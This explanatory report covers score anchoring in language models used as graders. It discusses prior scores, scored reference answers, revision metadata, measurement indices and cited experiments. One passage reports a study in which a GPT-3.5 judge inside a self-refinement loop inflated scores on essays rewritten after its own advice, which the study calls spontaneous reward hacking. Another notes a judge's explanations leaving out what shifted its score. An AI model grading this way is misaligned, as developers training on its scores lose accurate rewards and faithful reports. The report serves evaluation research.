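# Score anchoring in language models used as graders and evaluators

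## How AI judges score, and what anchoring means

An AI judge is a large language model that grades or compares pieces of work. AI judges now grade other models' answers, student essays, search results and scientific papers, and developers use their scores as rewards when training new models. Score anchoring is a shift in a judge's grade caused by another number in its input, called the anchor, such as the mark from an earlier round, the score attached to a sample answer, or another reviewer's rating. A grade that changes with the anchor while the work stays the same reflects something besides the quality of the work.

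The term "anchoring" comes from psychology, where researchers have studied the effect in people since the 1970s. Most of the vocabulary and the basic measurements also apply to AI judges, with a few adjustments.

### What goes into the judge and what comes out

An AI judge works from a prompt, which a person or a program assembles for each item. In *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe judging as a function with four inputs: the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item and, optionally, reference material. The main output is a result, often with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. In pointwise evaluation, the judge scores one item by itself. In pairwise evaluation, it picks the better of two, and in listwise evaluation, it ranks a list. The modes can give conflicting results. For example, a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4,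 then pick the second when it compares them side by side.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) uses an adapted prompt template that has the usual parts. It opens with a task description, which tells the judge to write feedback and then give an integer score from 1 to 5. Next comes an optional reference answer, which is a sample answer to the same question, labelled with a score of 5. The rubric follows, with one line describing each score, and then the original instruction and the response to be graded. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) lists similar optional parts for pairwise judging (a reference answer, example gradings, a rubric), all meant to make the verdicts more reliable. A reference answer labelled with its score also deliberately shows the judge a score before it grades.

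Working systems often give the judge metadata along with the text to be graded. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) imitated a workflow in which a text goes back for revision until it passes. Their judge receives the task, the answer and the rubric, and in one condition also the attempt number and the previous score. The previous score and the answer reach the model as parts of one long text. The judge returns a structured record with a score from 0 to 5, where 4.0 is the pass mark, an accept-or-reject decision, a rationale and any flags.

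### Why one answer can get several scores

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits, and it draws each token from a probability distribution over the possible next ones. It produces scores the same way, and a score such as 4.5 takes several tokens. Kapetanovic and colleagues recorded these probabilities for GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, as it scored one creative-writing answer with no anchor in the prompt. The leading digit was "5" with probability 0.926 and "4" with probability 0.074.

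The digit the model outputs depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. At temperature 0 the model takes the most likely token, so this answer should get a 5 every time. At temperature 1 it would get a score beginning with 4 in about seven calls out of a hundred. The odds at another temperature T can be found by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they add up to 1. At temperature 2 the "4" would turn up in about 22 calls out of a hundred, and at 0.5 in fewer than one. If the template asks for written feedback before the score, the score also varies because it depends on that feedback, which differs from call to call.

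The resulting noise is considerable. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict, and on the worst question 56% did. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers, which probably made the verdicts less consistent. But *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, even the most consistent judge gave the same judgment in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored 312 outputs three times each. All three scores agreed for 68.6% of the outputs, but the largest gap between scores for the same output was 25 points.

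Setting the temperature to 0 removes some of this variation, though often not all. Yagubyan still found inconsistent verdicts at temperature 0, and suggests that the cause may be how the provider runs the model, including details such as batching and floating-point arithmetic. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, traced between 38% and 100% of the variation in repeat scores to the sampling temperature, depending on the judge. Each judge's average severity was nearly the same at temperatures 0 and 0.7.

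Given that last result, a single score that changes after somebody adds a number to the prompt is very weak evidence of anchoring, since it might have changed anyway. Averaging over many calls reduces random variation but doesn't remove a systematic shift. An experiment therefore needs a baseline condition, in which the same judge grades the same work without an anchor, and enough calls or items to distinguish an anchoring effect from random variation.

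### Anchoring in people

The classic demonstration of anchoring is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. Subjects first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for subjects who started from 10 and 45% for those who started from 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

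People can also anchor on a number they produce themselves. In the same paper, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The right answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people multiply the first few numbers and then adjust too little from that partial result.

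Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, made the effect easier to compare across questions. A calibration group first gives estimates with no anchor. The experimenters then set a low and a high anchor at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates and show them to other people. From such data one can compute an anchoring index, which is the difference between the estimates under the high and low anchors, divided by the difference between the anchors themselves. For the wheel of fortune:

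(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchor number had no effect, and an index of 1 means people repeated it. Studies of people tend to calculate the index from medians, but for AI judges, which mostly score on short scales, mean scores serve the same purpose.

*Fooling with facts* (Yasseri and Reher, 2019) compares its anchoring index of 0.61 with the mean of 0.49 from Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions. Its subjects played a mobile prediction game in which they could unlock a hint before guessing, for example, how long a flight would take. Some players got the longest recent flight time and others the shortest. Both hints were true, whereas a wheel of fortune gives a random number.

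### Kinds of shift and kinds of anchor

Assimilation is a shift of the grade toward the anchor, as in all the examples so far. Contrast is a shift away from it, as when a judge that has just graded several excellent essays gives a decent one a lower grade than it otherwise would have. Both count as anchoring effects in this report, and they can partly cancel each other out when a study averages over many cases.

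An uninformative anchor is a number the experimenter sets at random, so it carries no information about the quality of the work. An informative anchor carries some, as the flight times did. Some movement toward an informative anchor may be reasonable, but a shift toward a random number is hard to defend.

A number can be random and still look informative. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew their "previous scores" at random between 0 and 3.99, for answers whose text never changed, but the prompt presented them as real earlier grades, so the judge could not know they were random. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) isolates the effect of looking informative, although for factual estimates rather than grading. The model sees a number 1.5 times too high or too low, which the prompt attributes either to an unrelated random-number generator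 or to a "reliable reference source". Jhang computes an anchoring index for each version, using logarithms because the quantities differ so much in size, and subtracts one from the other to measure how much the stated source matters when the number is identical.

For people, the source of an anchor seems to matter. The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* covers 2,601 effect sizes and finds a large average difference of about 0.83 standard deviations between high and low anchors. It also finds evidence of weaker effects, or none, when the anchor comes from a random number. The most famous anchoring experiment used a wheel of fortune to produce such a number, so it may be a poor guide to the size of the typical effect.

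"Anchor" also has an unrelated meaning in benchmark design. The number of model pairs grows quickly as models are added, so benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval instead compare each model's answers with those of one fixed model, called the anchor. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models as anchors and found that the strongest and weakest produced the least reliable rankings. A very strong anchor wins nearly every comparison, which reveals little about how the other models differ. This problem does not involve a stray number in the judge's prompt, and the rest of this report does not use "anchor" to mean a comparison model.

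### A simple model of the pull

The simplest way to put assimilation into an equation is a weighted average:

s = (1 − w)q + wa

Here q is the score the judge would give with no anchor in view, a is the anchor, w is the anchor's weight, and s is the resulting score. Choplin and Tawney (2010), in *Mathematically Modeling Anchoring Effects*, proposed this form for human estimates, borrowing it from Norman Anderson's earlier work on how people combine information.

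Suppose an answer would get 4.4 without an anchor, the judge sees an earlier score of 2, and the anchor's weight is 0.2. Then s = 0.8 × 4.4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.92. If the pass mark is 4.0, the answer fails when it would have passed without the anchor.

The shift from the unanchored score is w(a − q), so it grows with the distance between the anchor and that score. In the example, the anchor of 2 shifts the score by −0.48, but an anchor of 5 would raise it by only 0.12. Two studies could therefore find very different shifts in judges with the same weight, just because one used more extreme anchors. The anchoring index avoids this problem because it equals w under the model. Anchors of 2 and 5 give scores of 3.92 and 4.52, so the index is 0.60 divided by 3, or 0.2, which is the same as w.

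In people, q is hard to measure because a person's first estimate acts as an anchor on any later one. Choplin and Tawney avoided this problem in a study of 160 passengers on Chicago trains. Passengers first marked the height of the Sears Tower on a drawing, between two other skyscrapers, and then estimated it in feet. Half of them saw an anchor of 1,367 feet between the two steps. The other half's answers provided a conversion from marks to feet, which the researchers used to work out what each anchored passenger would have said without the anchor. The best-fitting weight was 0.47. With an AI judge, a new call with the anchor deleted measures q directly, apart from noise.

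The model is a baseline for comparison, and some results will not fit it. It assumes the same weight at every distance, which Choplin and Tawney treat as an open question. With a weight between 0 and 1 it can only produce assimilation, so contrast would need a negative weight. It also predicts that an earlier score of 1 will lower a 5 more than three times as much as an earlier score of 3.9 would. When Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1 with one creative-writing answer, the probabilities of the score digits were almost the same for every earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9. In that test, the presence of the block with the earlier score seemed to matter much more than the value of the score.

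### Measuring the shift

Experiments on AI judges report several measures besides the anchoring index, and an invented example shows how they differ. Suppose a judge scores five answers 4, 4, 3, 5 and 2 in the baseline condition, and 3, 4, 4, 4 and 2 when shown an anchor.

The total effect is the mean score with the anchor present minus the mean score in the baseline condition. Here it is 3.4 − 3.6 = −0.2. Its sign shows the direction of the shift, but rises and falls in individual scores cancel out in the mean.

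The mean absolute deviation is the average size of the change per item, whatever its direction. Three of the five scores moved by one point, so it is 0.6.

The flip rate is the share of items whose score or verdict changes when the prompt changes, in this case 60%. It counts a change of one point the same as a change of four. Li, Dou and colleagues use both the flip rate and the mean absolute deviation. They set the judge's temperature to 0 to limit random changes, which can produce a high flip rate on their own. Yagubyan uses the same term for the share of repeated verdicts that differ from the majority when the prompt stays fixed, so figures from the two papers are not comparable.

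Cohen's d is the difference between the two means divided by the typical spread of the scores (the square root of the average of the two variances). In the five-answer case it is about −0.2. It can be used to compare results across different scales, but it also depends on how much a judge's scores vary. A fall of 0.25 points gives a d of about −0.7 if the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.35, but only −0.25 if the standard deviation is 1.

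## Earlier scores given to the same answer

Judges often grade answers that have already been graded. If the earlier score is in the prompt, it can act as an anchor. It is harder to dismiss than a random number because it is about the same answer the judge has to score.

### How old scores stay in view

The obvious case is a revision loop, in which one model writes a draft, a judge scores it, and the draft goes back with comments until it passes. In a March 2026 post on long-running applications, an engineer at Anthropic described a loop for web design in which an evaluator scored each page on design quality, originality, craft and functionality and wrote a critique for the generator, over 5 to 15 rounds. The generator was told to keep refining if its scores were trending well and to try a different look if they weren't, so it worked partly from past scores. In a version for building whole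 applications, a score below the hard threshold for any criterion failed that stage of the work. The agents communicated by writing and reading files. In a setup like that, an earlier score can easily remain in the files and the judge can read it again.

Some designs hide part of the history from the judge. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* documents a feature that has an agent revise its work until it satisfies a rubric. The loop runs for three rounds by default and twenty at most. The grader has its own context window (the text a model can see at one time), which keeps the main agent's choices from influencing the grader. The separate window hides the agent's work process, but it hides earlier verdicts only if the software also leaves those out, and the documentation does not specify whether it does.

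A grader may also see a verdict from an earlier stage of a pipeline. For example, a weaker classifier may label a message, and a stronger model may then check the message with that label attached. Other judges are designed to see traces of their own earlier work. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judges that work in several steps, describes memory that carries the state of an evaluation from one step, case or conversation to the next. One kind of buffer stores evidence summaries and signs of support or contradiction, which later steps use to reach a verdict. Another keeps a condensed history of a long dialogue so that the judge can score the next turn without rereading everything. A model that writes, grades and rewrites a text in a single conversation also sees its own earlier scores.

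### An experiment with random earlier scores

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether an earlier score changes the next one. They used 20 tasks, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2, which did not serve as a judge, wrote one answer per task and was told to make each one "competent but not exceptional". The researchers screened the answers by hand and replaced any that were uniformly excellent or poor, because they wanted texts that would normally score between 3 and 5 on the 0–5 scale.

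Eight judges graded every text in three conditions:

- In the baseline condition, the prompt held only the task, the answer and the rubric.
- In the revision condition, it also described the answer as a revision.
- In the anchored condition, it described the answer as a revision and gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a "prior score".

The prior score was random but always below the pass mark of 4.0, because an answer that passed would not go through another round.

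Each judge graded each text 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures, from 0 to 2. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score. The smaller open models failed to do so most often. For Llama-3.2-3B, 27% of the sets of three matching calls had at least one score missing.

All the calls concern the same 20 texts, so the evidence is weaker than the number of calls suggests. A hundred calls on one summary are enough to measure quite precisely how a judge treats it, but they provide little information about how the judge would treat another. The researchers therefore calculated their intervals by resampling tasks. They drew five tasks at random from each category, allowing repeats, recalculated the average effect, and did this 10,000 times. The 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the results. It is wide if a judge's effect depends heavily on two or three texts.

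The table gives the total effect for each judge, with Cohen's d and the change in the share of answers that pass.

| Judge | Total effect | 95% interval | Cohen's d | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
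| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

The paper's headline result is that seven of the eight intervals lie below zero. This slightly overstates the effect, because the intervals for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B are only just below zero, and a fall of 0.025 on a five-point scale has no practical importance. A fairer count would be five judges with a clear fall, two with a very small one and one with none.

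Claude-4.5-Sonnet lost the most points, but its interval is by far the widest, so its drop must have varied a lot from text to text. Larger models were not consistently less affected. Among the three Llama models, the smallest was affected most, but the largest was affected more than the middle one. All eight judges date from 2024 or 2025, and the experiment provides no evidence of how newer models would behave.

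Averaged over the judges, scores fell by 0.34 points for factual answers, 0.32 for summaries and 0.28 for creative writing, but by only 0.05 for code reviews. Perhaps the judges had firmer grounds for their scores when they could check a review against the code. But there were only five texts of each type, so the difference could also be due to the particular code reviews in the set. The mean fall was between 0.21 and 0.27 points at all four temperature settings, with no trend.

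### When a pass becomes a fail

Users of a revision loop mainly need to know whether the answer passes. The researchers counted a score of 4.0 or more as a pass, regardless of the judge's own accept-or-reject decision. By that rule, the earlier score lowered the acceptance rate by 22 percentage points for Claude-4.5-Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1. The rate rose for two of the Llama models, but those increases are within the range of chance.

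A larger drop in mean score did not always bring a larger drop in acceptance. Gemma-2-9B's mean score fell by only 0.07 points, but its acceptance rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, while Llama-3.2-3B's mean score fell by 0.25 points and its acceptance rate by only 3.1 percentage points. The likely reason is how close the original scores were to the pass mark. A tiny drop fails many answers if their scores were right at the mark, and a larger drop changes few decisions if most scores were far from it.

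For example, GPT-4.1 graded one summarization answer about relativity 100 times without an earlier score and 400 times with one, all at temperature 0. The earlier scores were 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9, in equal numbers. The mean grade fell from 4.245 without an earlier score to 3.817 with one, so on average the answer went from passing to failing.

In a loop of grading and revision, one failing score could lead to another, because the judge sees the previous score when it grades the next draft. If a draft would pass 60% of the time without an anchor, the writer would need about 1.7 attempts on average. If anchoring lowered that chance by 22 points to 38%, the writer would need about 2.6. The extra rounds cost money and push the writer to change text that was already good enough.

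### Compliance verdicts checked by people

The main experiment shows that the scores shifted, but not which of the two scores was better, because the 20 texts have no correct score. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore ran a second test on 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each message compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older Llama model had also classified them and got 219 right, just under half. GPT-4.1 then judged the messages again at temperature 0.

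The first model mislabeled 222 messages, and for these the anchored prompt included its wrong label. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the errors (21.6%) without seeing that label and 25 (11.3%) when it was shown. Telling GPT-4.1 only that the item was a revision made almost no difference (23.0% corrected). These messages were hard for GPT-4.1 as well, since it repeated the first model's mistake 66% of the time without seeing the label, compared with 82% when the label was shown.

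The opposite test used the 219 messages that the first model had got right. For each message, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the wrong label in the prompt on 17 of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without an anchor, or about one in ten.

Both tests used only wrong labels, whereas a real pipeline would also pass on correct ones. It would have shown GPT-4.1 the correct label for those 219 messages, and the model might then have correctly judged some of the 52 it misjudged without help. A net gain of 23 there would have cancelled the 23 corrections lost in the first group. The data therefore show that a wrong earlier label lowers accuracy, but not whether this pipeline would be more accurate overall with the earlier labels hidden.

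### Step-by-step reasoning and a warning

The researchers tested two additional prompt instructions with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The first was to work through each criterion separately, using evidence from the answer, before scoring. The second was to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. Each cell of the table gives the figure for the baseline condition, then the figure for the anchored one.

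| Test | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score of the relativity summary | 4.245 → 3.817 | 4.458 → 3.825 | 4.500 → 4.043 |
| Accuracy on the 219 messages first labelled correctly | 76.3% → 68.5% | 68.0% → 62.6% | 74.4% → 74.4% |
| Errors corrected among the 222 messages first labelled wrongly | 21.6% → 11.3% | 36.9% → 22.5% | 29.7% → 22.5% |

On the summary, step-by-step reasoning increased the fall in score from 0.43 points to 0.63 and used 18% more tokens. The warning left the fall about the same, at 0.46 points. It raised the anchored mean to 4.043, enough for the answer to pass again, but it also raised the baseline score to 4.500, so the judge had become more lenient in general. Without a baseline condition, the warning would have appeared to work.

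The warning did better on the compliance messages. With it, accuracy on the second group was the same whether or not the wrong label was shown, although the interval for the difference runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of nearly 5. Even so, 7 of 163 correct verdicts switched to the assigned label. In the first group, the warning roughly halved the rise in repeated errors, from 15.8 points to 7.7. Step-by-step reasoning again had mixed results. It helped GPT-4.1 correct more of the old errors but lowered its accuracy on the other messages even when no anchor was shown, and 20 of its 149 correct verdicts on those messages switched to the assigned label.

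These results come from one judge, one summary and one set of messages, so they are a poor basis for ranking the two additions. They do show that the same warning can work on one task and fail on another.

### A pull toward the number or a penalty for failing

The scores in the main experiment moved toward the anchors, but this may not have been assimilation. Every anchor was below 4.0, and the researchers had chosen answers good enough to score between 3 and 5, so moving toward the anchor nearly always meant moving down. A judge that ignored the anchor's value and took some points off any answer with a failed attempt behind it would produce much the same table.

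The weighted-average model can't settle this. The earlier scores for the relativity summary averaged 2.475, so if the whole fall was a pull toward the number, the anchor's weight was

(4.245 − 3.817) / (4.245 − 2.475) ≈ 0.24

That is a plausible weight, but a flat deduction of 0.43 points for having failed would give the same two means. Varying the size of the anchor gives better evidence, but the results are mixed. Scores for this summary rose with the earlier score, while scores for the creative-writing answer from the previous section hardly moved.

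Besides a score, the anchored prompt contained an attempt number and a note that the text was a revision, neither of which was in the baseline. The revision condition included only the note. GPT-4.1 gave the creative-writing answer 5.00 in the baseline condition, 4.80 when the prompt called it a revision, and 4.36 with the full block of metadata, so the note alone accounts for about a third of the fall. The remaining 0.44 points could come from the score, the attempt number or the changed layout. Separating these would require a matched prompt with an irrelevant number, such as a ticket number, in place of the score. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such condition.

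The study also checked whether scores fell because answers near the top of the scale have more room to fall than to rise. It looked at the 60 combinations of judge and text with a baseline mean of at least 3.0 and below 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23 points, so the limit at the top of the scale can't fully explain the drop.

The compliance data are more helpful here, because a wrong label is neither high nor low. Nearly all of GPT-4.1's new errors matched the wrong label given in the prompt. Among the 219 messages, correct verdicts fell from 167 to 150, verdicts matching that label rose from 25 to 41, and verdicts matching the other wrong label went from 27 to 28. If the extra metadata had merely confused the model, the new errors should have been spread over both wrong labels. The pattern is good evidence of assimilation for categories,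 but numerical scores may not shift for the same reason.

Part of the shift might also be sensible. Judges' scores are noisy, so a second opinion has some value. The researchers cite work on human raters in which seeing earlier ratings can improve calibration. The judge had no information showing that the score was random, so giving it some weight was not obviously a mistake.

Relying on an earlier score is harder to justify in a real revision loop, where the score belongs to an earlier draft and the writer may have fixed the faults that caused it. If so, a judge that relies on the old score marks down the new draft for problems it no longer has. How much weight the old score deserves depends on how much the text has changed, which the judge can't tell from a line of metadata.

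The most useful next experiment would be to give a grader an answer that normally gets 4.2 and tell it that the answer earlier scored 4.9. The new score should rise if the grader is pulled toward the earlier number, and stay the same if the grader only penalizes answers that failed before. A prompt that reports an earlier rejection without any number would test the penalty on its own.

### Judges that know an answer has been revised

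Some evidence exists on revision histories that contain no score. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested judges for twelve biases, including what they call refinement-aware bias, in which a judge scores an answer differently when the judge's input shows that the answer is a refined version. A model answered 500 open-ended and general-knowledge questions, then polished each answer on request. The judge scored each polished answer from 1 to 10, once on its own and once with the conversation that led to it, including the original answer.

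| Judge | Polished answer alone | With its history | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5 | 7.51 | 7.68 | +0.17 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 8.31 | 8.45 | +0.14 |
| Qwen2 | 7.29 | 7.39 | +0.10 |
| GLM-4 | 7.64 | 7.73 | +0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 7.44 | 7.20 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT | 5.23 | 4.94 | −0.29 |

Four judges became slightly more generous and two slightly harsher. Ye and colleagues report no intervals for these averages, and they ran the judges at temperature 0.7, so the smallest changes may be noise. Readers of the paper can easily get the direction of the changes wrong. Ye and colleagues write in their discussion that the judge consistently scored refined answers higher, which doesn't fit the averages for GPT-4o and ChatGPT. The table in their first version, posted in 2024, gave only the size of each change, without its sign.

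That version also includes an example in which GPT-4o graded answers to a problem about a man who has to dig a well at his new home. It gave the original answer 6, the polished one 7, and the polished one with its history 8. Its comments were similar each time and never mentioned the refinement as a reason for the score. The example illustrates how a judge's explanation can omit something that influenced the score, but it is not typical of GPT-4o, because the history lowered that model's scores on average.

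These changes are small compared with the drops for Claude-4.5-Sonnet and GPT-4.1 in the earlier-score experiment, particularly since the scale here is almost twice as long. This suggests that knowing about a revision does not by itself cause a large, general drop, and that a failing score contributes to the drop. The comparison is loose, however, because the models differ and the history in this test included the whole first answer. A weaker first draft could make the polished one look better by contrast, which a line of metadata cannot do.

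An older paper, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), tested a judge that could see its earlier scores along with the rest of the history. GPT-3.5 acted as both author and judge of college application essays, starting with 23 written by people. In each of five rounds, the judge scored and commented on an essay, and the author rewrote it. The judge could see either one or three previous rounds. Human graders and a second copy of the judge scored the same essays without any history.

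The judge inside the loop gave the original essays about the same scores as the human graders, but it scored the rewritten ones much higher. A copy of the judge without the history stayed close to the human scores. Since both copies graded the same essays, something in the history must have raised the scores. Anchoring to the earlier scores is unlikely to explain this, because they were lower and would have held the later ones down. The judge may have been biased toward scoring essays as improved after its own advice, or the earlier drafts or comments may have affected its scores.

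The inflation appeared when author and judge could see the same number of previous rounds. When one saw a single round and the other saw three, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was no longer statistically significant. The judge still saw at least one old round in those runs, so an old score in the prompt was not enough to inflate the new one. GPT-4 inflated its scores less than GPT-3.5 did in the same loop.

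## Reference answers and examples that carry a score

Designers add scored examples to a judge's prompt to change its scores, whereas earlier scores mostly end up there as a side effect of the workflow. Because some shift is intended, it is harder to say when an example has become a harmful anchor.

### Why designers show the judge a score

Judges can interpret rubric wording such as "mostly accurate" differently. One may reserve a 5 for flawless answers while another gives it to anything without an obvious mistake. A scored example narrows the range of interpretations. Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, explain that a bare instruction gives a model little guidance about the expected standard, while examples tie it to a concrete one. The judge in *Taming Variability* (2025), which grades short answers from 0 to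 100, sees three examples with low, middle and high scores, intended to stop it from bunching its scores in one part of the scale.

In *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system that searches a pool of graded student answers for pairs that closely resemble each other but are one mark apart. It then generates an explanation of why each answer got its mark and not the neighbouring one. These pairs show the judge what separates one mark from the next. Chu and colleagues report better grading than with examples picked for similarity alone, especially on borderline answers.

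An example that leads a lenient judge to take half a point off every answer may be a useful correction. It becomes a problem when it pulls scores toward its own score regardless of the answers' quality. Under the weighted-average model, an anchor of weight w shrinks the gap between any two answers to (1 − w) of its original size but keeps their order the same, so the judge gets no better at telling good answers from bad ones. Suppose three answers would get 2, 3 and 5 without an example, the example carries a 4, and w is 0.3. The scores become 2.6, 3.3 and 4.7, which moves the average toward 4 and reduces the spread from 3 points to 2.1.

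### Essay marks with the right average and the wrong order

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar real case, in which five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked 55 physics scripts of five essays each. Without examples, the models marked more harshly than people did, and their marks varied more. With marked example essays in the prompt, their average mark came close to the human average, and their marks varied less than the human marks. Their agreement with people on which scripts were better stayed near zero.

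Checking only the average would make the examples seem to have fixed the judge, even though its ranking could still be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues illustrate this with a marker who should give five essays 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 but gives them the same marks in reverse order. The marker's average and spread are correct even though the ranking is reversed.

The essay result is consistent with the example marks pulling the judge's scores toward them, but it doesn't prove that they did, because a judge that had only learned the usual range of marks would produce the same pattern. Unreliable human marks may also be part of the problem, since no judge can agree closely with them.

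Examples also seem to need a rubric. In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), which covers a bioinformatics course, models given graded examples without a rubric scored submissions too high. Prompts with both gave the best results. Examples alone worked reasonably well for simple questions, where a few graded submissions probably resemble most of what students write.

### Reference answers labelled from 1 to 5

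*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* tests scored reference answers most directly. Li and colleagues began that work after using a judge to evaluate a financial advice assistant. They were surprised to find that adding one example of a 4-point response shifted the scores of unrelated responses.

Li and colleagues tested five judges on four datasets. Only two, BiGGen Bench and FLASK, came with reference answers, all of them full-mark answers. To get references for scores 1 to 4, they had one OpenAI model write a response to fit the rubric's description of each score and another check the fit, repeating this until the response passed. The baseline prompt had a rubric but no reference.

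When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 judges tended to give the responses they were grading scores close to the reference's. A reference scored 5 didn't distort the distribution of scores in the same way, but it still changed many individual scores. The table compares its flip rate with that of listing the rubric from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5, which adds no information.

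| Judge | BiGGen Bench, reversed rubric | BiGGen Bench, reference scored 5 | FLASK, reversed rubric | FLASK, reference scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 45.5% | 23.4% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 39.0% | 21.9% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 37.6% | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 36.5% | 32.2% | 40.5% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31.0% | 35.4% | 27.4% | 48.6% |

In nine of the ten comparisons, the reference changed more scores than the reversed rubric did. For GPT-4o, the changed scores moved by an average of 1.2 points on BiGGen Bench and 1.6 on FLASK, calculated by dividing its mean absolute deviation by its flip rate.

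Yet a reference answer scored 5, the full mark, also gave some of the best agreement with human scores. Without a reference, GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.567 on BiGGen Bench and 0.553 on FLASK. In a separate check, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o a full-mark reference, had it score each response three times, and took the majority vote. The correlations were 0.605 and 0.634, though the voting may account for part of the gain. Li and colleagues recommend a full-mark answer for designers who want to include a reference.

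### Separating the number from the text

Two features of this design make it hard to say how much of the shift was anchoring. First, the text of the reference changed along with its score, so a reference labelled 2 was also a poor answer. Because the prompt called it a reference answer, a judge might have treated it as the standard to match and marked down good responses for differing from it. That would produce scores near 2 even if the number itself had no influence.

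The baseline had no reference of any kind, and a full-mark answer can show the judge a fact it didn't know or a step the response left out. So some of the 45.5% of GPT-4o's scores that changed on BiGGen Bench were probably corrections, and the flip rate counts corrections the same way as errors.

A cleaner experiment would keep one reference text and vary only the score attached to it. Take an answer that human graders put at 3, and show it to the judge labelled 2, labelled 4 and with no label, along with a baseline condition that leaves it out. Suppose the mean scores came out like this (the numbers are invented):

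| Prompt | Mean score |
|---|---|
| No reference | 3.6 |
| Reference without a score | 3.3 |
| Same reference labelled 2 | 3.0 |
| Same reference labelled 4 | 3.5 |

The text alone would then lower the score by 0.3 points. The number would have an anchoring index of (3.5 − 3.0) / (4 − 2) = 0.25. Repeating the test with references of different quality would show whether the result depends on the text.

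Even here a judge would have some reason to follow the label, because a 4 on a middling answer suggests a generous marking standard. The spread of the scores would help to distinguish adopting that standard from being pulled toward 4. A more generous standard would raise most scores by a similar amount, while a pull toward 4 would also bring them closer together.

Yoshida (2024), in *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, ran a pilot that came close to this design. GPT-3.5 graded 200 essays with three examples in the prompt, one high, one medium and one low. The scores attached to these examples were 5, 3 and 1 in one version; 4.5, 3 and 1.5 in another; and 4, 3 and 2 in the last. The last version agreed best with the expert ratings. But Yoshida used the pilot only to choose the example scores for the main study, and reports agreement but not how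 far GPT-3.5's grades moved. The middle example score was 3 in every version, so the pilot varied the spread of the example scores but not their level.

### One scored example from the same category

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, added a scored example because they expected it to anchor the judge and hoped this would make its scale steadier from one query to the next. They used 1,753 usable queries from RewardBench 2, each with one correct response and three worse ones. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored each response separately from 1 to 10. It got a query right only if the correct response scored higher than all three others, so a tie for the top score counted as a mistake.

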